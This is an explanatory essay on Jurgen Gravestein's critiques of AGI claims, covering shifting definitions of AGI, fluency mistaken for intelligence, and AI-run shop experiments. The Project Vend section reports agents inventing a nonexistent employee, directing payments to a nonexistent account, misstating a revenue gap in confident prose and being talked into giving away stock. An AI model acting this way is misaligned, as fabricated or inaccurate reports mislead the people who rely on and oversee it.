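# Jurgen Gravestein's critiques of AGI claims and AI industry hype

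## Gravestein's newsletter and the disputed meaning of AGI

Jurgen Gravestein is a conversation designer, meaning he plans how chatbots and voice assistants talk with their users. He writes the newsletter *Teaching computers how to talk*, where he has argued since at least 2024 that people credit language software with more intelligence than it has, and that belief in the coming of artificial general intelligence resembles a religion. His profile at the Conversation Design Institute, a conversation design firm, lists him as its "employee number one". He helped large companies design and deploy AI assistants there, then became a Delivery Solutions Architect at NiCE Cognigy, which sells customer-service AI. An older profile in UX Magazine describes the job as helping companies "drive business value with conversational AI". He therefore has first-hand experience of making assistants work for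 paying clients, and a commercial interest in clients wanting the modest, working kind of AI that he builds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Hype here means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence.

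Gravestein's main complaint is that people hear fluent language and wrongly assume a mind behind it. In his view, the field encourages this mistake by borrowing words from the study of humans, and confident forecasts of AGI then rest more on conviction than on science. *The Intelligence Paradox* describes what an LLM does as "mimicry combined with near-perfect recall". He was less dismissive by the autumn of 2025. In *We Are Living In The Age of Science-Fiction*, he asked whether stories about AGI and superintelligence are magical thinking and answered only "Maybe".

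The essays that bear most directly on AGI and hype are these:

- *The Intelligence Paradox*, 8 April 2024, on language fluency as a stand-in for intelligence.
- *Religion 2.0*, 20 August 2024, which Gravestein subtitled "When AI and religiosity become intertwined."
- *Agents, Agents, Agents*, 20 January 2025, with the subtitle "Real innovation or clever marketing-speak?"
- *Good Enough AI*, 5 February 2025, to which Gravestein gave the subtitle "It's not a space race, but a race to the bottom."
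- *We Are Living In The Age of Science-Fiction*, from about September 2025, to judge by the news it discusses.

### What the term has meant

The term AGI was vague from the start. In an account reprinted on the blog New Savanna (2022), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls emailing friends for help with a book title. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought "intelligence" was a vague idea and doubted that any real intelligence would ever be totally general, but he liked the alternatives less. The blog describes the term as aspirational and not tied to any particular technology or mechanism.

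OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI in economic terms. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article about an OpenAI model released in 2025, gives the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "outperforms" requires more than matching human performance. "Economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing as well as accountancy, so the definition extends well beyond intellectual tasks. "Most" is vague because OpenAI did not specify whether to count jobs, tasks or wages, and the three counts could give different answers.

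Even careful reporters can change the definition when they paraphrase it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. That is stricter than the Charter, which requires only "most" such work, but also more lenient, because the Charter requires a system to outperform humans rather than match them.

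A second criterion came out of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Their contract attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, so the two companies needed a condition that lawyers could check. According to press reports from late 2024, they agreed on a financial one, which The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* gives as a system that performs valuable tasks and generates "at least $100 billion in profit". Profit can be verified, unlike "most economically valuable work", but it also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing, which are not properties of the machine.

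The Decoder also reports that by early 2025 OpenAI had stopped describing AGI as a single dramatic breakthrough and begun describing it as a continuous process of small improvements. Such a process has no obvious endpoint. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was by then calling AGI "a very sloppy term", according to *Artificial General Intelligence* in the newsletter The Enlightened Spectator.

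OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless came close to announcing AGI when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when journalists at the press briefing asked whether this model was AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model," and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He told them he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Forlini's account, he reasoned that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, so calling Astra the first was "reasonable". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* gives a fuller version, in which he guessed that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

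At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in the trade publication The New Stack that the technology writer Siegler reproduces in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Over eight years, OpenAI had used the term to mean a level of economic performance, a sum of money, a gradual process and something like an ideal.

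### GPT-6 Astra under two definitions

These differences matter because the same machine can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* suggests that the term should usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark". For example, AGI could be defined as coping with unfamiliar situations as well as people do, with ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning in situations new to the model, as the benchmark.

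Astra passes the test, with Forlini reporting a score of 99.9% using an enhanced harness, the set of tools around a model that help it complete a task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra had beaten the foundation's baseline for how efficiently people act, and so had effectively reached human level on the benchmark. However, the score was 66% with the benchmark's standard harness, so anyone who applies this definition must first decide whether the tools count as part of the system. Kamradt was also describing performance only on ARC-AGI-3, and did not say that a system which reaches human level there is AGI.

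Astra fell far short of the $100 billion criterion on launch day, when only a limited set of organisations could use it and it had earned almost nothing. It could meet the criterion some years later without any change to the model, if enough customers paid enough for it. It might also never meet it if a rival sold something equally good for less.

It is unclear whether Astra meets the Charter definition of AGI. OpenAI's demonstrations showed it formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, all of which people are paid to do. Axios cautioned at the time that it was unknown how well the model would handle such work in the real world without critical errors. A model that works inside software also doesn't do jobs such as nursing or plumbing, and whether that disqualifies it depends on how the word "most" in the definition is interpreted.

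Researchers have tried to define AGI more clearly. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, which doc.surf's *Artificial general intelligence* summarises. A "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one, the equivalent of superintelligence, outperforms all of them. The group placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging". A later paper, *A Definition of AGI*, uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard, as quoted by Daily Planet. Both proposals leave out physical work, which OpenAI's Charter includes. A system that runs a company's accounts, legal department and software better than its staff could therefore be AGI by DeepMind's definition but not by OpenAI's.

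### Vagueness and exploitation

Critics of the term "AGI" tend to combine two complaints that need different evidence. The first is that the term is vague, a problem that would remain even if everyone used it honestly. The second is that companies exploit this vagueness by choosing whichever meaning suits them at the time. A list of inconsistent definitions does not prove this accusation about their conduct.

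The leading laboratories all have AGI as their goal, but there is surprisingly little consensus on what it is, as jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* observes. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on when AGI would arrive, where one speaker thought it might never happen and another thought it already had. Two informed people can only disagree that much if they mean different things by AGI or have no shared way of checking for it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan considers "general intelligence" even harder to define than "intelligence" and finds AI researchers often overconfident about measuring either.

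Incentives explain the second complaint. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a commentary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that defining AGI as AI that can carry out any intellectual task a human can sets a very high bar, so developers who want to announce success will be tempted to lower it. The public will then assume the announcement refers to the older, more ambitious definition. Siegler thinks this is roughly what happened in September 2026. With no agreed definition and no contract at stake, he argues, Brockman was treating AGI as what it had become, "a marketing term", and had nothing to lose by doing so.

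The timing fits that reading. While the contract gave the term "AGI" legal force, a declaration would have had consequences for both companies. Once that provision was gone, a declaration could bring publicity without those consequences. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Brockman could have been sincere even if he chose the timing for convenience. He hedged, called the concept fuzzy in the same briefing, and gave a reason for changing his mind about how AGI would arrive.

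Gravestein makes neither complaint in quite this form. He comes nearest to the first in *Religion 2.0*, where he writes that the shape AGI will take "remains unclear" and might be autonomous agents, humanoid robots or interfaces to the brain. He is less concerned there with the definition than with people's certainty that AGI is coming. He argues that nobody knows whether such a system is possible, so the belief that it will arrive this decade or the next is "entirely faith-based". To support the comparison with religion, he cites The Atlantic's report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party. He also half-jokingly proposes his own test for AGI, that an AI should start its own religion.

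The argument goes too far with the word "entirely". Forecasts about things that are not settled science can still rest on evidence, such as how fast systems have been improving. A chant at a party shows fervour, but it is little evidence of whether the people chanting had grounds for their belief. Still, Brockman's phrase "spiritual concept", two years later, fits Gravestein's argument very well.

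Gravestein mostly relies on others when discussing how people exploit the confusion caused by describing computers in psychological terms. In *The Intelligence Paradox*, he quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna C. Nobre on people who "exploit the confusion for their purposes and interests, often financial", and adds that language can be "wielded by the powerful" to shape what the public expects. One could fairly apply the point to the definition of AGI, but Gravestein does not do so in that essay.

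A good reply to all this is that a vague word can mark a real change. Adults exist even though nobody can name the day a child becomes one. The novelist Robin Sloan argued along these lines in a passage that Willison (2026), a software developer, posted on his blog in January. Sloan grants that nobody will ever know exactly when AGI arrived, but holds that "generality has been achieved". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were each trained for a particular purpose, while training on language produced something that people can use for almost any purpose. (Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI on similar grounds in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.) The change also shows up in figures that do not depend on how AGI is defined. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 66% on the standard harness, while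 OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%.

The comparison with adulthood works when there is one scale with a blurred line somewhere along it, but machine abilities may not lie on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Schneider uses it to argue against the assumption that progress runs in a straight line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. If she is right, more precise measurement will not settle whether such a system "matches" people, because the answer depends on how much weight people choose to give each ability. This does not refute Sloan's narrower claim that something new and general has appeared. Gravestein later allowed for that claim too, writing in 2025 that even those who reject the idea of a godlike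 machine must accept that people have already built "machines that we no longer fully comprehend".

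## The argument that fluent language is mistaken for intelligence

Gravestein makes his fullest case against crediting chatbots with intelligence in *The Intelligence Paradox*, from April 2024. He had noticed people talking about humans as if they were machines ("people are next-token-prediction machines, too") and about machines as if they were human. He blames language for this rather than ignorance or stupidity.

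### Fluency as a proxy

Gravestein argues that people judge intelligence by fluency, which leads to two errors. They often underestimate people who stutter, and they overestimate systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's current model when he wrote. He calls this pair of errors the intelligence paradox.

Overestimating a machine because it produces fluent text has long been called the ELIZA effect. Mind Matters' *Computer Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s to converse with users as a psychotherapist might. He modelled it on Rogerian therapy, in which the therapist mostly turns the client's statements back into questions, so the program needed almost no knowledge of the world. Gravestein stresses that simple pre-programmed responses were enough to give users an illusion of understanding and empathy. He also quotes a warning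 much like the critics' own from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described ChatGPT just after its 2022 launch as "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness".

These examples support the modest conclusion that fluency alone is poor evidence of intelligence. People who stutter can be highly intelligent, and ELIZA could carry on a conversation with no intelligence at all. But it doesn't follow that fluent systems lack intelligence, just as it doesn't follow that fluent people are stupid. To show that GPT-4 or its successors lack intelligence, Gravestein needs a separate argument about what goes on inside them.

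Gravestein begins with an example from photography. Someone can ask Midjourney, an image generator, for a picture in the style of Helmut Newton, and the result may look like Newton's work. But Newton used a camera, while Midjourney computes an image with a statistical model. Gravestein concludes that similar outputs can come from entirely different processes.

Gravestein differs here from most people who say that AGI is close or has already arrived. The usual definitions of AGI are based on performance, such as how much paid work a system can do or how it compares with skilled adults. Gravestein cares about how the system achieves that performance. A machine could therefore meet every performance definition and still fail his, though an employer deciding whether to buy it would learn little from his objection.

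Judging intelligence by process also risks what computer scientists complain of as the "AI effect", in which people decide that whatever a machine has just managed never required intelligence. A critic can avoid that charge by saying in advance what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, and Gravestein eventually names some conditions.

### Words borrowed from the study of minds

The second half of his argument concerns conceptual borrowing, a new field's adoption of words from an older one. He takes the idea from Floridi and Nobre's *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), which appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* later the same month. The article begins with the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who argued in 1922 that modern political concepts are theological ones made secular. The omnipotent God, for example, became the omnipotent lawgiver. Floridi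 and Nobre think something similar happens whenever a new science appears. It develops faster than its vocabulary, so its researchers take words from neighbouring fields, and those words keep their old associations.

One of Floridi and Nobre's examples is "attention." In psychology and neuroscience, it means prioritizing the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing, while in an LLM it is a calculation that weights each word in the text being processed. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarities negligible, but people who hear that a machine "pays attention" tend to imagine something closer to human attention.

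Gravestein's own example is "hallucination". To a psychologist, it is a sensory experience that feels real but is imaginary, while in AI it means that a model has produced false text. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that "confabulation" would be a better word. That term also comes from the study of people, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented stories without meaning to deceive. If it fits better, then "hallucination" is a bad comparison, but borrowing from psychology is not always a mistake.

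Brain scientists have in turn borrowed terms from computing. They describe neurons as "encoding" information and sending it along "channels", and an influential 1967 psychology textbook compared studying the mind to working out how someone had programmed a computer. Floridi and Nobre grant that this borrowing helped make the mind a subject for experiments, but they think it can also reduce a person's experience to firing rates. Someone who has absorbed both vocabularies will easily conclude that people are next-token predictors too.

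Floridi and Nobre charge that some people exploit the confusion for money, and their main historical evidence is the name of the field. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", recalled in a 1973 debate that he did so while trying to raise funds for a summer study in 1956. Floridi and Nobre call this a marketing move, but McCarthy also gave another reason for it. He and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the title "Automata Studies", because Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy. Most of the papers turned out to be about automata, and few addressed the goal that interested McCarthy. He therefore resolved "not to fly any false flags anymore" and to name the goal itself, human-level intelligence. The name may have helped him raise money, but it was also an honest statement of his goal. It misleads people when they take it as a description of existing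 systems.

Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a more recent example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who defended training AI on copyrighted material by asking whether it is fair use if he reads textbooks and creates new knowledge from them. Mitchell replies that nobody could make this case about Google's Gemini if they thought of it as a library rather than a version of a person. The word "learning" therefore has commercial value to companies facing copyright claims. Nadella may well believe the comparison, so the example shows that these companies benefit from the confusion, but not that anyone caused it deliberately.

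Floridi and Nobre end with a hope that Gravestein leaves out. They doubt that anyone can reform the vocabulary, but think people may stop being misled by it. "Horsepower" began as a sales comparison. James Watt needed to persuade buyers that his steam engine could outperform horses, so he measured how much work a mine horse did and defined the unit as 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in a minute. People now use the word without thinking that engines are like horses.

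The precedent is less reassuring for chatbots. Only the word "horsepower" makes people associate a steam engine with a horse. But a chatbot calls itself "I" and answers questions in good prose, so the ELIZA effect keeps reinforcing what the borrowed words suggest.

### Twenty thousand words a day

Gravestein objects most strongly to the word "learning", and supports the objection with figures from a paper that the AI governance writer Luiza Jarovsky had shared. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or about 36.5 million over five years. An LLM trains on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) within weeks or months.

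If a token is roughly a word, a trillion tokens is about 27,000 times what the child has heard. A child hearing 20,000 words a day would need about 137,000 years to hear that many. This is good evidence that children don't acquire language the way LLMs do. They must rely heavily on something other than the quantity of words, whether that is inherited brain structure, seeing and handling things, or other people's responses.

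However, the two learners acquire different abilities. A five-year-old can hold a conversation but can't write software or summarise a contract in several languages. Some of the extra text goes into knowledge that no child has, so the ratio overstates how inefficiently the machine learns the same thing. It also counts only words, not what the child sees and touches.

Gravestein says he is asking whether "learning" is the right word for such a different process, not how efficient the process is. The figures can't show whether it is, because a large difference in quantity isn't necessarily a difference in kind. A student who needs a thousand lessons to learn what another learns in one has still learned it. Floridi and Nobre quote a standard definition of machine learning that doesn't mention human development and requires only that a program learn from data and "generalize to new data". By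 that definition, the test is how well a model handles new material, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

His better argument is that a child never stops learning and becomes more intelligent by doing so, whereas an LLM stops learning when its training ends. This difference is real, since using a model does not ordinarily change the parameters set during its training. Continuous learning is also an important part of human intelligence, but a mind can think without it. People with severe amnesia can reason well about what is in front of them despite forming no lasting memories, and a model can work with new information in a conversation.

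### GPT-4 and the charge of mimicry

Gravestein concludes that an LLM can only "reproduce and remix knowledge" that was in its training data, which he calls mimicry with near-perfect recall. The claim of near-perfect recall is hard to reconcile with his own discussion of hallucination. Mitchell reports that chatbots confidently summarise books that don't exist, which a system with near-perfect recall would not do. An LLM's use of its training data is therefore less exact than looking things up.

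Researchers disagree about whether training on text can produce more than mimicry. Mitchell explains the training with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. Grammar alone makes "under" a poor guess, but preferring "deserved" to other verbs takes some grasp of what grades are for, or at least of how people write about them. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argues on these grounds that a system that predicts text well enough must have learned a model of the world behind the text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

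Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023, is a good case for applying Gravestein's argument. *The Intelligence Paradox* does not discuss the paper, but Gravestein says people overrate GPT-4, the model it evaluates. Based on demonstrations with an early version, Microsoft's researchers credited GPT-4 with general intelligence, shown by "core mental capabilities" such as reasoning, creativity and deduction. Floridi and Nobre worry about borrowed psychological terms of this kind.

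The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus attacked the paper the day after it appeared. He called its claim silly because it was so open to interpretation, and asked whether a calculator or ELIZA might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. He wrote that GPT-4 still hallucinated and was unreliable, and that even the Microsoft researchers acknowledged it had not solved planning on complex tasks. One of his readers replied that AGI had never meant perfection and that ordinary people are unreliable too. The reader thought GPT-4 already fell within the human range on most subjects.

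Marcus considered secrecy the deeper problem. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had solved a problem or been trained on the answer. His colleague Ernie Davis pointed out that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data. A researcher who invented a problem and tried it on the model might spoil it as a test for the next researcher.

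This objection applies to Gravestein as well as Microsoft. He claims that an LLM reproduces only what its training data included, but he could not inspect that data. Marcus shows that Microsoft had not ruled out mimicry, but he does not show that the model was only mimicking.

Researchers can partly get around the secrecy by using publication dates. Mitchell describes a test of GPT-4 on programming problems published before and after its training data ended in 2021. It did exceptionally well on the older problems and much worse on the newer ones, which strongly suggests that its training data included many of the older problems or their solutions. So there was real evidence for the charge that the model Gravestein was writing about was recalling answers.

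Evidence about the internal workings of a later model is less favourable to him. The journalist Mathew Ingram describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how the model completed a couplet. Claude followed a line ending in "grab it" with one about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Ingram took the analysis to suggest that Claude is more than a giant autocomplete. A rhyming line has to end on a word that fits both the sound and the sense, and a system that never prepared for the ending would often fail to find one. Predicting the next word can evidently involve more than "mimicry" implies, though preparing a rhyme falls far short of understanding hunger or rabbits, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

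### What a machine would have to discover

Gravestein writes that to become intelligent, AI must "learn how to learn", progress on its own and discover the laws that govern the universe, as people had to do when they lived in caves.

The reader who proposed "confabulation" also objected to this, saying that he had discovered no laws of the universe himself and so didn't hold it against AI that it hadn't either. The objection is strong if Gravestein's condition applies to individuals, because nearly everyone would fail it. But his "we" may mean humanity as a whole, in which case he is comparing one program with the combined efforts of thousands of generations. We can't tell from either comparison whether the program is as intelligent as a person.

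His half-joking alternative, that an AI should start its own religion, would be a poor test if anyone took it seriously. An LLM can already write scripture on request, and it would become a religion only if people believed it. Since the ELIZA effect makes people see a mind behind fluent text, a machine might pass because people made the error the essay warns against.

The condition about discovery is more useful, because people can compare it with what AI systems have done. In The Yale Review, Mitchell credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Recalling old solutions is not enough for either, because the Olympiad sets new problems each year and open problems have no known answers. Mitchell does not separate LLMs from other kinds of AI in that list. GPT-6 Astra's result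 on ARC-AGI-3 is clearer evidence, because that test uses situations that are new to the model.

Recall alone can't explain such results. The ELIZA effect can't either, because fluent wording doesn't make a wrong answer correct. Gravestein could still call the solutions remixes because they build on existing knowledge, but human mathematicians build on existing knowledge too. If solving a previously unsolved problem counts as remixing, then calling a solution a remix doesn't identify a weakness.

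These results do not strictly meet his conditions. The answer to a mathematical problem is not a law of nature, and people took part in the work on long-standing problems that Mitchell mentions. Success on new problems also doesn't show that a model has learned how to learn, but it is strong evidence against the narrower claim that an LLM can only reproduce what people have already put in.

Mitchell's essay supports Gravestein's warning against inferring general ability from one impressive skill. She writes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. AI abilities are "jagged", so a system can do very well on one problem and fail on another that a person would see as much the same. She describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's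 number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

Fluency may be a tolerable guide to ability among adults speaking their own language, with exceptions such as people who stutter, because the two tend to develop together in people. LLMs acquired fluency by a different route, so the usual inference no longer holds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar" intelligence from "strange" intelligence, which does not follow the patterns of ability and inability that people expect. On their view, someone can accept Gravestein's warning about fluency without concluding that LLMs have no intelligence.

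The same caution applies to an Olympiad medal, which is little guide to whether a company can trust the model with its accounts. Mitchell was writing in June 2026 about tests from the year before, and newer models may no longer get the problem about Oliver's kiwis wrong. But the broader unevenness persisted in November, when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

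### Gravestein's later essays

In *Teaching computers how to talk*, Gravestein repeatedly warned against mistaking software for a person. In March 2025 he published *AI Is Not Your Friend*, subtitled "Your computer does not care about you." By September his tone about the technology itself had changed. In *We Are Living In The Age of Science-Fiction*, he wrote that the stories people used to tell themselves "are rapidly becoming reality", and gave the example of *Her*, a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI. He conceded that the technology was moving fast, but this does not withdraw his earlier argument. People can fall in love with a chatbot whether or not it understands them, and the ELIZA effect suggests that some will.

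In November 2025 he published *A Conversation Between A Philosopher and an AI Researcher*, subtitled "About AI as a new kind of cultural and social technology." The subtitle closely matches the title of *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2025, so he was probably taking up their proposal. They argue that large models are better understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, print and libraries, than primarily as intelligent agents.

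This is close to the "reproduce and remix" of 2024, but it doesn't reproach models for failing to think, since nobody faults a library for that. It also fits the point about scientific laws, which people discovered over generations by building on one another's records. It is harder to reconcile with models' success on unfamiliar problems, because no library has ever solved one. A defender could answer that anyone who solves a problem with a model is drawing on other people's work through it, which is what Farrell and colleagues say such models are for. But that answer describes a person working with a model better than a model working through a new puzzle by itself.

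## What products and company conduct show about AGI claims

A promise that a language model will do a particular job is easier to judge than a claim that it understands anything, because people can eventually inspect the work. In 2025 Gravestein wrote several essays about AI products and the companies that sell them, and later events have supported some of his doubts more than others.

### The year of the agent

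In *Agents, Agents, Agents*, published on 20 January 2025, Gravestein asked whether agents were a real innovation or "clever marketing-speak". An agent is a program built on an LLM that can answer questions and also take actions, such as searching the web, sending messages or running code. OpenAI had just promised agents for that year. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls Altman's forecast that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke of ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

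Weil described an errand, booking a room, while Altman described a material change in companies' output, which would show up in their accounts. A company could deliver the first and still let investors keep expecting the second. Altman said only that the change "may" happen, which makes his forecast hard to refute, though Newport's title a year later treats it as a failure.

Gravestein published *Good Enough AI* two weeks after the essay on agents. In it, he called the contest between AI companies "a race to the bottom" rather than a space race. A company that believes it is in a space race can justify almost any spending, because the first to arrive wins. In a race to the bottom, sellers undercut one another until nobody earns much.

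### Claude runs a shop

On 30 June 2025 Gravestein published *Why Claude Can't Run Your Business (Yet)*, about Anthropic's Project Vend. In that experiment, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model running it, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes because the full history of the business would have exceeded the amount of text it could process at once.

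Claudius started with $1,000 and finished with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Many of its mistakes involved simple arithmetic. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time, it also told customers to pay into a nonexistent account.

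Claudius could discuss some of these mistakes sensibly but did not correct them. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, it praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. This illustrates Gravestein's 2024 point that an LLM stops learning when its training ends. The notes could have made up for that, but in this case they did not.

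On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this or exactly how the model recovered.

Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" but that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures, and expected newer models to help too. Gravestein makes much the same allowance with his "(Yet)". Anthropic added that such a manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases. A system could meet this standard for good enough AI while falling far short of AGI.

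### What later rounds found

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers, a browser to compare suppliers, and constant access to what it had paid for each item. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which offset much of the savings. One of its messages to Claudius set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, gave current revenue as $2,649.20 and put the gap at $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. The message was written in brisk, managerial prose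 ("Execute with discipline"), an example of how fluent language can hide a mistake.

Forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer was one of the changes that helped most. Anthropic says it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters. The improvement is hard to credit to the models alone, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the procedures during the same months. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

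Employees who wanted to cause trouble still could. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run their own test, the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its whole stock.

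Andon Labs went from the vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business boomed in the first two weeks. However, two weeks is a short trial, and an AI-run café may attract people who come mainly out of curiosity.

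The San Francisco store has a worse record. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store's AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. A month later, Slashdot relayed an account of the news site SFGate's visit to the store, under a headline that described it as having no customers and losing money fast.

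Models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending business for a year and ranks the models by their final bank balance, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,514.70, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. The benchmark and the San Francisco store may not use the same model, so the comparison is loose, but a simulated profit clearly doesn't guarantee a real one. "Can't run your business (yet)" was a fair judgement in June 2025, and it was still fair in autumn 2026 for an AI manager without close human support.

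### Altman's changing tone

Gravestein also compares what AI executives say now with what they used to say. In *The Intelligence Paradox* (April 2024), he quotes Altman's 2022 description of ChatGPT as "incredibly limited" and remarks that Altman "sounded a lot more humble back then". Altman's tone varied much more in the following years.

| Date | What Altman said |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | ChatGPT is "incredibly limited" |
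| Early January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" this year |
| Later in January 2025 | The public should "cut your expectations 100x" |
| June 2025 | "The takeoff has started" |
| August 2025 | AGI is "not a super useful term" |
| July 2026 | We are "in the singularity" |

In AI, "takeoff" means a period in which progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI helps to build better AI. The "singularity" is the point after which that progress is too fast for people to predict.

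The list does not show confidence rising steadily. In January 2025 Altman raised expectations, then within weeks tried to dampen rumours that OpenAI was about to release AGI, saying the company had not built it. Some of the statements are compatible, since he could believe that progress was accelerating and also think "AGI" a poor name for where it was heading. He had called the term sloppy months before August 2025, so his remark that month was less of a sudden retreat than it looked.

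The timing still invites suspicion, because a company whose new model has disappointed people has an obvious reason to stop talking about AGI as a finish line. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after years of anticipation, and many users found it underwhelming. Gravestein published *Reflections On GPT-5*, subtitled "And where we go from here," on 18 August.

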